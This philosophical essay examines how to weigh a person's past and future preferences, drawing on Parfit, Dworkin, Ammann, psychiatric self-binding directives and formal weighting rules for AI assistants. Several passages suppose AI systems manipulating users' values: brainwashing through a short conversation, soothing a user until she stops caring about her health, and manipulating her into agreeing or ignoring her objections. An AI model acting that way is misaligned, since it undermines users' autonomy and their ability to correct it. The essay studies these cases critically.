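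Marcus Singer also pressed an old puzzle about duties to oneself in 1959. A person who is owed a duty can normally release the other person from it, so someone with a duty to herself could cancel it whenever she liked. Pettigrew can answer that Blandine's past selves no longer exist and so cannot release her. But this answer works only if those selves are enough like other people for her to owe them anything, so it depends on the picture of a person as a group. Someone who thinks there is only one Blandine, who has changed her mind, will see nobody to whom she could owe anything.

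### Whether a desire must last until its object occurs

Pettigrew's argument also assumes that Blandine can still benefit her past selves. Philosophers who think people benefit from getting what they want disagree about this, because they disagree about when the person benefits.

Chris Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), requires a desire and its object to overlap in time. If I want fame today and get it tomorrow, when I no longer care about it, my desire has not been satisfied in the way that matters for my well-being. On this view, the ride in Brandt's roller coaster example would do the boy no good, because his wish will almost certainly be gone by his fiftieth birthday.

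But this requirement also excludes some present desires. Aneri now gives police work 3, but she will have lost that opinion by the time she is an established officer. If only desires that last until their object occurs can count, we compare the 7 she would give police work as a police officer with the 6 she would give conservation work as a conservation officer, and police work wins however strongly she objects to it now. Pettigrew rejected judging each moment by the self living through it because it gives this same result. Chinara's case is also a problem for the requirement, since her desire to have written a novel will disappear just as she finishes it.

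Dale Dorsey's *Desire-Satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (2013) places the benefit at the time of the desire. On this view, if Blandine joins the band, she makes her teenage years go better than they otherwise would have. Nothing in the past has to change except how it relates to what came later, just as a forecast made in January can turn out in March to have been correct. Dorsey's view fits well with Pettigrew's claim that we benefit people, including the dead, by bringing the world closer to what they valued.

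Ben Bradley, in *Well-Being and Death* (2009), finds such results hard to accept, because how well someone is doing at a time seems to depend on what is going on at that time. If a girl spent a miserable winter practising scales, nothing she does ten years later changes that. Placing the benefit at the time when the desired thing happens is no easier to accept if the desire has gone by then, since the grown-up Blandine would benefit from something she doesn't want. Bradley, who thinks that well-being consists of pleasure, sees this as a reason to doubt that satisfying desires is what makes a life go well.

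Desires about the past are also a problem for Heathwood's requirement. A man may want very much to have been a good friend to someone who has since died. The friendship is over, so it can't overlap in time with his present desire, but whether he was a good friend seems to matter to him now. Eden Lin, in *Asymmetrism about Desire Satisfactionism and Time* (2017), argues that desires about the past need different treatment from desires about the future.

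All of these are theories of what is good for the person who has the desire, but people often want things for other reasons. Fernando wants to give to charity because the money would help strangers. If Heathwood is right, the gift will do Fernando no good once he has stopped wanting to make it. But it would still help the strangers, so he may reasonably give his present wish some weight.

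## Which changes of preference should count

Pettigrew attributes the dying atheist Bill's request for a priest to fear, and Brenda's to a genuine change of values. If fear had changed Bill's values, so that he would still want a priest after recovering, he would hold the same new preference as Brenda, just as firmly. Many people would still take hers more seriously because of how she came to it.

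The history of a preference is often useful evidence of whether it would survive calm reflection and full information. If panic makes someone want a priest, he may stop wanting one when he calms down. Some people hold that history also matters in itself, so that a preference with a bad origin counts for less even if it would survive both. This view is harder to establish because it requires a way to tell good origins from bad ones.

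### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, part of a series on AI and changing values, distinguishes three kinds of change:

- Replacement: Anna used to eat meat, but she has changed her mind about the moral standing of animals and is now a vegetarian.
- Development: Bob has long valued courage, and he now values compassion as well.
- Refinement: Clara thought honesty meant not telling lies, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people in other ways.

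Anna's two selves disagree about dinner. Bob's earlier self had no view about compassion, so he has little reason to object. Clara's earlier self might even say that the later one has worked out what she meant. But her original value did not determine the result. Ammann points out that Clara could have refined her idea of honesty differently, for example by deciding which white lies are acceptable.

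Ammann holds that a change of values is genuine only if it could have gone another way. Otherwise the person is developing a value she already had. For example, a child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. Ammann also argues that people must sometimes form new values, because they meet situations they had never imagined and so could not already have had a view about.

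Ammann calls a change legitimate or illegitimate according to how it came about, regardless of whether the new values are good. In her main example, Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening to it and comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love it, but after joining a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Ammann's provisional explanation is that Daniel directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Finley's case falls between these two, because Finley became obsessed with jazz after a recommender system supplied a stream of videos about it.

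*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper that makes the same argument, concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of preference nor prevent legitimate ones. To follow that advice, a developer needs a test for legitimacy. Besides Ammann's, the obvious candidates are whether the earlier self would approve of the process, whether the later self approves of it in hindsight, and whether the change would have happened without outside influence.

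### Approval beforehand and afterwards

Asking the earlier self about the process is fairer than asking about the result, since people can agree to hear an argument without agreeing to its conclusion. This test correctly rules out Elsa's change of preference, because she would never have agreed to the cult's methods.

Asking people beforehand whether they accept an influence on their preferences fails in a case from Armstrong's *New circumstances, new values?* (2017). Most people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, but most do object to brainwashing people until they will obey any order and betray their old ideals. Armstrong asks what we should say if a pleasant ten-minute conversation has the same effect as brainwashing. He thought that no human could do this to most other people, but that an AI might, and he noted that people have fallen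 in love in less time. If we ask someone beforehand whether they mind a short chat, they will say no, because they assume that short chats are harmless.

We could also tell her the chat will leave her without her present ideals, and she would sensibly refuse. But warnings like this would block real learning too. Suppose a man believes foreigners are dishonest and is offered a month's work with several of them. If we tell him he will come to trust them, he may turn the job down, because he thinks trusting foreigners is how people get cheated. His objection rests on the mistake the job would correct. A better-informed version of him would not object, but that version would already have changed his mind.

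The later self's approval gives the right answer about this man, since a year afterwards he is glad he took the job. But it gives the wrong answer about Elsa, because she now loves jazz and is grateful to the cult. Later approval is not enough on its own, because successful manipulation can produce the approval along with the new preference. The more thorough the manipulation, the less likely the victim is to have doubts, and the more easily the change passes this test.

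People's gladness about a past choice can mislead them even when nobody has manipulated them. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses about parenthood because they reason from being glad that their children exist. A father who loves his daughter will be glad she was born even if his life would have gone better without children. His gladness is reasonable, but it is poor evidence that he made the better choice.

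### Outside influence and the power to resist

One test is whether a change would have happened anyway. This separates Finley, whose obsession depended on the recommender, from a woman who gradually loses interest in nightclubs as she gets older, which probably did not depend on anyone in particular. But the test gives the wrong answer for teaching. Roshni might never have cared about poetry if her grandmother had not taught her, and nobody thinks this makes her love of poetry suspect. Changes that no one caused also pass the test, even those that few people would want to defer to, such as the loss of interest in friends that comes with depression. And applying the test requires deciding what would have happened instead, the same difficulty that Carroll and colleagues have with inaction.

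Ammann's own test, whether the person could have resisted or reversed the change, gives the right answer for Daniel and Elsa. It also excludes the change caused by Armstrong's conversation, since the woman does not realise there is anything to resist. Finley's case is less clear. They could have closed the app any evening, but a recommender can encourage compulsive use and so weaken the ability to stop.

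Parenthood is a harder case for this test. Having a child often changes what people care about, and they cannot undo the change by choice. New parents would therefore fail the test, though hardly anyone thinks their new concerns deserve less weight.

### Experiences that change the person judging them

The philosopher L. A. Paul uses parenthood as her main example of a transformative experience. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) explains that such an experience teaches someone what it is like, which she could not have known without having it, and changes what she cares about most. Tasting Vegemite for the first time probably teaches someone what it tastes like without changing what she cares about most.

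Paul also imagines that Dracula offers you the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted are delighted, including one who used to find the idea of drinking blood revolting. They tell you that only a vampire can understand. They may have discovered something wonderful, or the bite may have distorted their desires. You have never been a vampire, and your friends judge vampire life by preferences they gained from becoming vampires, so neither you nor they are well placed to compare the two lives.

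Some philosophers think that the earlier self is less ignorant than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already has some evidence about parenthood. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they cannot describe. It still seems rational to look. Paul's objection about authenticity applies here too, since people who look are not choosing based on what the experience will be like for them. Her solution, according to a review of her book *Transformative Experience*, is to choose partly for the value of discovering what the new life is like, whether good or bad.

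The mystery box example is persuasive because we assume that looking inside does not change the standards people use to rate it. If it did, they might all praise the box even if it had brainwashed them. Former cult members are better judges of a cult than current members because they have had the experience but no longer feel the loyalty it produced. This is another reason to want changes to be reversible, since people can judge a change in this way only if they can undo it.

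Combining the tests does not solve the problem either. This is how the main cases come out:

| | Earlier self approves of the process | Later self approves | Would have happened without outside influence | Could resist or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel and jazz | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Elsa and the cult | No | Yes | No | No |
| The man and his foreign colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
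| A willing new parent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The ten-minute conversation | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The last two rows are identical, so no rule that uses only these four answers can accept the parent's change and reject the one caused by the conversation. The parent knew that her priorities would probably change, even if she could not imagine how that would feel, while the woman in the conversation had no idea. The baby also had no plan to change its mother's values for its own purposes. A good test would therefore also have to take into account what the person knew about the coming change and what the source of the influence was trying to achieve.

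In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who do more than accept an unknown change. They work towards values they do not yet hold, as Daniel does with jazz. He acts on what Callard, quoted by Ammann, calls an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Callard calls his reason for listening proleptic because it rests on a value he can only partly see so far. She regards aspiration as a rational way to acquire values.

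When someone aspires to a change, their earlier self can approve of it without blocking learning. Daniel lets his later self judge how good jazz is, but he keeps control of the process and can give up if he is still bored in three months. But some good changes don't start with an aspiration. Brenda may have had no inkling of faith before she saw the *Pietà*, and the man who distrusted foreigners did not aspire to trust them. An aspiration can also lead someone to people who would harm them, as it would have if Elsa had joined the cult because she was curious about jazz.

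### The fox and the grapes

A lack of options can also change what someone wants. In an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes that he cannot reach and says they are too green. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people adjust in this way to what is possible for them. Adaptive preferences are a problem for theories that measure justice by how well people's wants are satisfied. Keeping the grapes from the fox deprives him of nothing he now wants, but he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he could not have them.

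LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people adapt their preferences without being aware of it, to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* that adaptation is bad for autonomy because its cause is hidden from the person, so she has not decided on the preference for herself. He contrasts it with character planning, in which someone sets out to change what she wants. For example, a runner with a ruined knee might take up swimming and work at enjoying it.

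Colburn adds that the means can be hidden from the person as long as the decision to change her preferences is not. Someone who fails to change her own preferences might ask an expert in covert persuasion to do it. Alice could likewise ask her assistant to make her like vegetables by any harmless trick. She would then have chosen her new taste, even if she never noticed the tricks.

Donald Bruckner, who defended adaptive preferences in 2009, thinks that philosophers have condemned too many of them. The runner's love of swimming seems worth acting on even if it developed without any plan. Bruckner's test for whether such a preference is a good one is roughly whether the person endorses it when she reflects on it. He admits that this needs more work, because people can reflect and still endorse something irrational, and requiring full information would ask too much of them. His test also relies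 on the later self's approval, so it has the same weakness that Elsa's case revealed. Someone who has adapted to mistreatment may sincerely endorse the low expectations she formed because of it.

Bruckner also distinguishes a fox who wrongly believes that the grapes are sour from one whose tastes have changed so that he now finds the same grapes too sour. Tasting one grape would correct the first fox's belief, but the second fox might still find it too sour.

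How much an adapted preference should count also depends on the decision. Suppose a man uses a wheelchair, the only cinema in his town has steps, and he has come to prefer watching films at home. A friend buying him a present can rely on that preference and give him a film. The cinema's owner cannot use it as a reason not to build a ramp, because the steps helped to produce the preference.

The same distinction applies to manipulation. Elsa enjoys a jazz concert as much as Daniel does, and refusing to take her would penalise her for what the cult did. But her enjoyment does not justify the cult's methods. An assistant that has changed a user's tastes can keep serving her new ones, but its developer should not treat her satisfaction as proof that the change was acceptable. How a preference arose affects its weight more directly when the preference conflicts with an earlier one. If the cult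 persuaded Elsa to hand over money she had saved for her sister's education, the coercion is a good reason to give more weight to her earlier wish.

### Rules for how preferences form

A developer who accepts this needs limits on influence as well as a measure of satisfaction. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that an AI system should maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being over a whole period of use, subject to five constraints:

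- Inner coherence: the system must not create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how it went.
- Bounded influence: the system must not move her preferences too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual errors behind her preferences must not be expected to grow.
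- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Armstrong's brainwashed woman could pass several of these. She endorses what happened to her, her new values do not conflict, and she may not have acquired any false beliefs. An assistant could also improve Alice's inner coherence by soothing her until she stopped caring about her health. Much therefore depends on bounded influence. If Δₜ is the distance at step t between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under the baseline, the constraint has two parts:

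Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

Here B is the total influence allowed and δ is the most allowed at any one step. The total adds up the distance from the baseline at every step, so a lasting change keeps using up the allowance. A pupil who becomes one unit fonder of mathematics and stays that way for 100 steps uses 100 units, while a craze of ten units that passes after three steps uses only 30. δ limits the distance from the baseline, not the speed of change as Kanwal and Tran describe it, so a system could move someone the full distance in a single step. Comparing expected preferences can also miss a system that is equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes, since the two may cancel out. These faults look repairable, and Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch.

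The choice of baseline is harder to fix. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest a comparison with a human tutor, and the pupil's fondness for mathematics might then hardly count. They accept that a baseline of no intervention suits attempts to limit manipulation but not cases such as addiction, where protecting someone's agency may require changing the course she is on. The baseline also determines whether a system counts as preventing change. In one of Ammann's examples, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby, and it picks one based on the tastes he already has. This counts as influence only if the baseline includes whatever he would otherwise have discovered, which nobody knows.

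Someone therefore has to choose the baseline, the limits and the self whose endorsement counts. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices are normative and that their five constraints are not the only reasonable ones. A company that profits from attention has a motive to set generous limits. If users set their own limits, each user chooses as one of her selves, perhaps after the assistant has influenced her. A government that set the limits would be deciding how far its citizens' values may change.

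Kanwal and Tran defend their proposal by arguing that designers already make such choices, usually without stating them, and that a formal framework lets people examine and dispute them. This is a good answer to the complaint that the proposal brings value judgements into engineering, because building a recommender to maximise clicks already involves a value judgement. But it does not settle which standard a developer should adopt when the earlier self would forbid a change that the later self is glad of, as with the man who distrusted foreigners.

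## Wishes about how one's other selves should count

People often have wishes about how much their own earlier or later preferences should count. The man who distrusted foreigners might have told a friend in advance to ignore whatever he said after a month of working with them. A year later, he might tell the friend to forget that instruction.

An early self may want to bind later ones, as Alice did in January when she asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food. A later self may want to disown or honour an earlier one. Blandine could ask her friends never to mention the band again, or she could feel that she owes her younger self, who practised all those scales, an evening of music a week. A person may also want every moment of her life treated alike, without favouring the one at which she is asked.

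We can't settle a dispute between a person's selves just by following one self's wish about how the others should count, because that self is part of the dispute. If the assistant obeys January Alice because she asked first, it has already assumed that January Alice may decide how much March Alice counts.

### The Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man making the request as only his later self. In middle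 age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

Normally, the person who received a promise can cancel it, unless something clouds his judgement. A smoker might make a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, and the friend can refuse him later however much he begs. Odysseus's crew were right to leave him tied to the mast while he listened to the Sirens. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that his wife can still consider herself bound if she believes that she made her promise to a young man who no longer exists. It would then be like a promise to a dying friend to look after his children, which nobody can release her from.

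Parfit claims that his view of personal identity makes the wife's attitude more plausible, though he doesn't claim that it proves her right. He compares a person to a nation. Once we know how far the English people and their institutions survived the Norman Conquest, there is no further fact about whether England survived it. Similarly, where a person's psychological connections to his past are weak, we may speak of successive selves.

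Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts Parfit's account of promises and argues that it defeats the young man's plan. On that account, a promise binds only the self who makes it, so the young man cannot sign away land that his middle-aged self will inherit. His plan treats the two selves as one person for disposing of the land, but as two people for releasing his wife from her promise.

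Beck also points out that the wife has aged. If about twenty years were enough to replace her husband with a new self, they may have replaced her too, in which case the promise no longer binds her. Her marriage vows would have lapsed as well, so the Russian would have no wife, and nobody would be entitled to revoke the document.

If the years have only weakened the links between the selves, Beck says, the wife has a weaker obligation, and her husband, who still has many of his earlier memories and character traits, has some right to release her from it. This seems closer to how people change, but it makes the wife's decision harder because she has to decide how much the earlier and later husband's wishes should each count, which the promise does not specify.

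Another reply is that the young man was always more than a self of the moment. Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* argues that careers, friendships and plans make sense only if the person who chooses them continues, so anyone who makes such choices already identifies with her future. Korsgaard also thinks that people who change through their own choices can remain the same agent however different they become, while changes imposed wholly from outside can break the continuity. If the Russian gave up socialism after years of studying what it would do for the peasants, then by this standard he is still the man who received the promise and can release his wife from it. The answer is less clear if comfort slowly wore away his ideals, since he neither chose that change nor had it forced on him.

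Sympathy for the wife may also depend on what the ideals are. In the 1984 version of the story, which Beck quotes, the young man fears becoming what he calls his "corrupted later self". Suppose a young landowner had made his wife promise never to let him give the estate away, and he became a socialist at fifty. The promise has the same form, but many people who want the first wife to hold firm would want the second to give in. If so, their sympathy depends on which self they think is right about the land.

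### Directives for a psychiatric crisis

Some people with severe episodic illness make a similar request of their doctors in a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, which gives advance consent to compulsory admission or treatment during a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person and a member of the treatment team sign the directive, and that the person cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

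*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Respondents were asked whether doctors should respect a person's advance plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode of illness. Of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought this was a good idea and 10 per cent did not. Support was 82 per cent among the 565 who gave usable reasons, but 77 per cent is the better guide because undecided people seldom explained their answers.

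Of the supporters who gave reasons, 89 per cent said illness distorts their thinking. This puts the ill self in the same position as Parfit's smoker. Some said they become a different person when ill, but the case for a directive doesn't require this. Gergel and colleagues report that most people seemed to assume a directive would take effect only once illness had impaired their ability to decide about treatment. Under such a rule, people with sound judgement, including the middle-aged Russian, could still change their minds.

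Sixty-five of those who gave reasons opposed the idea. Of these, 40 per cent said that what they think during an episode is valid, and 40 per cent objected on grounds such as autonomy or human rights. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoys being manic, gets a lot done and makes important changes that would be impossible in hospital. This person might have written a directive covering only depression, but expected a psychiatrist to push for one covering mania too.

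Others worried that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document. In that case two well selves disagree, so illness is not a reason to prefer the earlier self's wishes.

The survey is better evidence of why people support these directives than of how many do. Only 5.6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed it, counting carers, and the question opened with the statement that some people think the idea is good. Still, inexperience of compulsory treatment doesn't seem to explain the support. Among those who gave reasons, 36 per cent of supporters had been detained under mental health law, against 25 per cent of opponents.

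Most respondents described illness as something they remembered or expected to return. One supporter said they had held very different views when they were last detained. The survey therefore mainly records what people think of their ill selves while they are well, and they might answer differently during an episode. But people with bipolar disorder usually recover and can then judge what their doctors did. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which many people who had received involuntary treatment later considered it justified. For these people, the selves before and after a crisis may both support treatment, with only the self during it objecting.

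Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008. According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, the writer must be at least 16, and an independent physician must confirm the writer's mental capacity. The directive has to describe the circumstances that call for treatment, the treatment itself, its maximum duration and the conditions for ending it. The earlier self therefore gains control over a limited period, not over the rest of the person's life as the Russian attempted.

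The law has had little effect so far. Legal authorisation for treatment under a directive can take more than four weeks, which is too slow for a crisis. The Dutch interview study *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few people complete a directive and that compulsory care seldom relies on one.

Dutch patients can also refuse treatment in advance, but this gives them less control. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that doctors can override the refusal of someone whose mental health condition puts her or others at risk of harm, if the case meets the legal criteria for compulsory care. According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, these criteria require that a mental disorder cause the risk and that the treatment be proportionate and a last resort. So an early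 self who asks for treatment in a dangerous crisis is more likely to get her way than one who refuses it. No set of weights for early and late selves would capture this difference, because Dutch law protects patients as well as enforcing their earlier wishes.

### Directives for dementia

A person with advanced dementia will not recover and look back on what her doctors did. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student had described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She liked music and peanut butter sandwiches, and she read mysteries although she lost her place from day to day. Dworkin asks us to suppose that, while still competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics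 would probably cure.

Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole good. Because Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, he concludes that she has not changed her mind and that her earlier decision is still in force. He accepts that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but thinks doctors who did so would violate her autonomy.

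Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who write such directives often know little about dementia and may imagine it as worse than it is. Healthy people similarly underestimate the quality of life on dialysis. A competent person who learns more can revise her decision, but Margo can't, so a directive may preserve a mistake. Dresser also doubts that most people care about the overall shape of their lives as much as Dworkin supposes. She thinks doctors should attend to what Margo can enjoy or suffer now.

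The argument about ignorance is good, but it doesn't apply to everybody. A nurse who had spent twenty years on a dementia ward might sign the same document with a clear idea of what she was refusing. Dworkin and Dresser would still disagree about her, because Dworkin gives priority to a person's considered view of her life and Dresser gives it to the patient as she is now. Agnieszka Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) questions this contrast, arguing that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, such as being useful to others, after they have lost the ability to plan their lives. Such a patient's current values, as well as her pleasures, can be weighed against her earlier wishes.

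Margo also differs from the Russian, who asks his wife to disregard his younger self, because she probably can't form a wish about how much her earlier self should count. Dworkin infers from this that the directive stands. Dresser could answer that Margo has not agreed to it either, and that her inability to object is not a reason to let her die while she is enjoying her life.

In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on the case of a doctor who had ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's in 2016. The woman had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a nursing home for people with dementia, but a later version said she wanted it when she thought the time was right. By the time she lived in a nursing home, she could no longer make that decision. She often said she wanted to die, but at other times she said it was too soon. The doctor put a sedative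 in her coffee without telling her. She moved during the procedure, and her family held her while the doctor completed it.

A lower court had cleared the doctor, and the Supreme Court let that decision stand. It held that a doctor may follow an earlier written request when a patient can no longer express her will, if the law's other conditions are met, including that she is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor may interpret the request using other evidence about what the patient wanted, and must watch for words or behaviour suggesting that the request does not fit her present situation. No doctor is obliged to carry out such a request.

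This ruling wouldn't allow euthanasia for a contented Margo, because she is not suffering unbearably. The earlier self must have asked for euthanasia, and the later self's condition must justify it. This is safer than letting either self's wishes decide alone, but it was hard to apply to the woman in the nursing home because she had left the timing to a later self who turned out to be unable to choose.

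### Three ways to combine the selves' wishes about weights

Suppose both selves can say how much each should count. The statistician Morris DeGroot described a related procedure for groups in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). Each member gives a weight to everyone's opinion, including her own, and replaces her opinion with the weighted average. Under fairly general conditions, repeating this leads the members to agree. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed a similar approach in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981). Both models were meant for groups, so applying them to one person's selves is only an illustration.

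Let an early and a late self assign these weights:

| | To the early self | To the late self |
|---|---|---|
| Early self's wish | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Late self's wish | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The simplest rule lets the self who is deciding set the weights, which are (0.9, 0.1) if the early self decides and (0.4, 0.6) if the late self does. A second rule averages these two pairs of weights, which gives (0.65, 0.35).

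Averaging gives both selves an equal say over the weights, even though neither wants equality. A third rule makes each self's say over the weights equal to the weight it ends up with. If e is the early self's final weight, then

e = 0.9e + 0.4(1 − e)

This simplifies to e = 0.5e + 0.4, so e is 0.8 and the late self gets 0.2. Mathematicians call these weights a fixed point because using them to combine the two rows gives the same weights again. We can also reach them by repeated averaging. Starting with equal weights gives the early self 0.65. Averaging again with weights of 0.65 and 0.35 gives the early self 0.725, and another round gives it about 0.76. Each round halves the distance to 0.8.

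The choice of rule can determine what happens to the Russian's land. Suppose that, on a common scale, the young man rates giving the land away 10 points above keeping it, and the older man rates keeping it 30 points above giving it away.

| Rule | Weights (early, late) | Points for giving | Points for keeping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The early self decides | 0.9, 0.1 | 9 | 3 | Give |
| The late self decides | 0.4, 0.6 | 4 | 18 | Keep |
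| Average | 0.65, 0.35 | 6.5 | 10.5 | Keep |
| Fixed point | 0.8, 0.2 | 8 | 6 | Give |

The fixed point rewards a self that refuses to give the other any weight, even though it seems the fairest of these rules because it takes both selves' wishes about weights seriously. If the early self assigns (1, 0), the equation becomes e = e + 0.4(1 − e), whose only solution is e = 1. The early self then gets all the weight, although the late self asked for 0.6. Under the average rule, the same refusal would raise the early self's weight only from 0.65 to 0.7.

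More generally, if the early self offers the late self a share a, and the late self offers the early self a share b, the early self's weight at the fixed point is b/(a + b). This weight depends only on the ratio of the two offers. Offers of 0.1 and 0.4 give the early self a weight of 0.8, and so do offers of 0.001 and 0.004, although in the second case each self wants nearly all the weight for itself. If neither self offers anything, every division is a fixed point, so the rule doesn't select one.

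January Alice gave her later requests no weight, so this rule would give her full control if March Alice gave her any weight. Someone who wants all moments treated alike is especially easy to exploit. If her early self weights both selves equally (0.5, 0.5) and her late self gives all the weight to itself (0, 1), the late self gets full control.

Giving other members little weight is less worrying in a group that is trying to find the truth. An engineer may be right to give no weight to a passer-by's opinion of a bridge. But selves who disagree about what to value are competing for control, and one self may give another little weight only because it wants to prevail.

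It would be better if no self could raise its own weight by what it says. With two selves, this is possible only if the rule ignores what both of them say. The two weights add up to a fixed total, so a self that can't affect its own weight can't affect the other's either. The weights must therefore be fixed in advance.

A rule for three selves could do better. For example, a person's young, middle-aged and old selves could each divide a third of the total weight between the other two. Geoffroy de Clippel, Hervé Moulin and Nicolaus Tideman studied such rules for partners sharing money in *Impartial Division of a Dollar* (2008). But a self could still help its allies, as the young Russian would by giving his whole third to whichever later self was less attached to the land.

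### Who chooses the rule?

The young Russian would most like to set the weights himself, then to use the fixed point, then the average, and last to let his older self decide. The older man ranks these options in the opposite order. If they vote on a rule, someone has to decide how much each vote counts, and they will disagree about that for the same reason. This creates a regress, because every method of settling the dispute needs another method to justify it.

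The weights at the fixed point also determine how much each self's opinion about weights counts. This ends the regress only if each self assigns the same weights at every level. The older Russian might give the young man a weight of 0.4 in the decision about the land, because he still admires the young man's idealism, but no weight in deciding who should settle such disputes, because the young man had never run an estate.

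Pettigrew avoids the regress by letting the present self set the weights, since someone has to act and only the present self can. This is reasonable when a person decides for herself, but it would not satisfy the young Russian, who will no longer be the present self when the older man asks for the land.

Parfit compares a person to a nation, which has a shared history. Korsgaard thinks a state is a better comparison, because its citizens have adopted a procedure for resolving conflicts and planning together. A person could adopt such a procedure too, for example by deciding never to change her will within a month of a family quarrel, or to let an old commitment lapse only after she has wanted to drop it for a year.

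Such procedures help even though they don't remove the regress. One self adopted the waiting period, and a later self may want to abolish it. States usually handle the same difficulty by allowing amendments but making them slow. A person who could change her own rules only slowly would be protected from a decision made on a bad evening without being bound for life, but she would still have to settle how long to wait. A month is too short to test whether the Russian has really lost his ideals, and too long for someone who wants to withdraw from a medical trial.

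### Wishes that refer to themselves

Suppose January Alice had told her assistant, "Ignore whatever I say about how much my wishes should count." That instruction is itself about how much her wishes should count, so obeying it means ignoring it, which leaves the assistant no reason to obey. The assistant could disregard the instruction and still listen to everything else she says about how much her wishes should count. It could also apply the instruction only to what she says later, which seems more natural, but then January Alice is trying to bind March Alice.

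A different problem arises when a person wishes for that very wish to have more weight. Suppose the wish starts with a weight of 1, and the person wants it increased by half its final weight. The final weight x has to satisfy x = 1 + x/2, so x is 2, and the wish's weight has doubled only because the person wished for it to increase. If the person wants it increased by its whole final weight, the equation is x = 1 + x, which has no solution.

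Armstrong's procedure in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* sets to zero any effect a value has on its own weight. Two values could still affect each other's weights, so he also puts all the values in an order. Each value starts with an initial weight, which the values before it can raise or lower, but not below zero. He repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

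Armstrong designed this for one person's values, not for selves at different times, but Alice's two messages can illustrate it. Suppose that in January she wishes, with a weight of 2, for her March wish to be disregarded, and in March she wishes, with a weight of 1, for her January wish to be disregarded. Each wish reduces the other's weight by its own weight.

| Order | January's wish | March's wish |
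|---|---|---|
| January first | 2 | 0 |
| March first | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

January's share of the total rises from two-thirds to three-quarters. If March Alice did not attack January's wish, the averages would be 2 and 0.5, and January's share would be four-fifths. So a wish also gains weight under this procedure by attacking others, though less than it gains under the fixed point by refusing to defer. Armstrong claims no deeper justification for the averaging. He says readers uninterested in the mathematics can skip it because it contains "no real insight".

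His 2019 procedure uses a single order instead, and each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it. This works well within one self. Alice's wish to care less about burgers ranks above her taste for burgers, and a wish to stop fussing about her diet could rank above both. But January Alice's wish about March and March Alice's wish about January refer to each other. Ranking one above the other means deciding which self has authority, and the order was supposed to help with that decision.

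The 2018 version also lets people's values change parts of the procedure, but not how it calculates the weights. Armstrong doubts that many people have strong intuitions about how to resolve their contradictions, and he expects that anyone who does will mostly be trying to protect some particular value. This seems true of the young Russian, who would hardly care about fixed points if they didn't affect the land.

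Armstrong leaves two self-referring wishes unresolved. One is a person's wish to agree with whatever values an AI attributes to her. The AI could satisfy this wish by manipulating her until she agreed, which she might well object to. The other is the urge to reject any account an AI gives of her values. Armstrong suggests that if she would object equally strongly to every account, the AI may as well ignore the objection. If she would object more to some than to others, the AI can weigh her annoyance against her other wishes. This is sensible when the objection is only a reflex, but she may also object because the account is wrong, and an AI that has learned to ignore her objections would miss the error.

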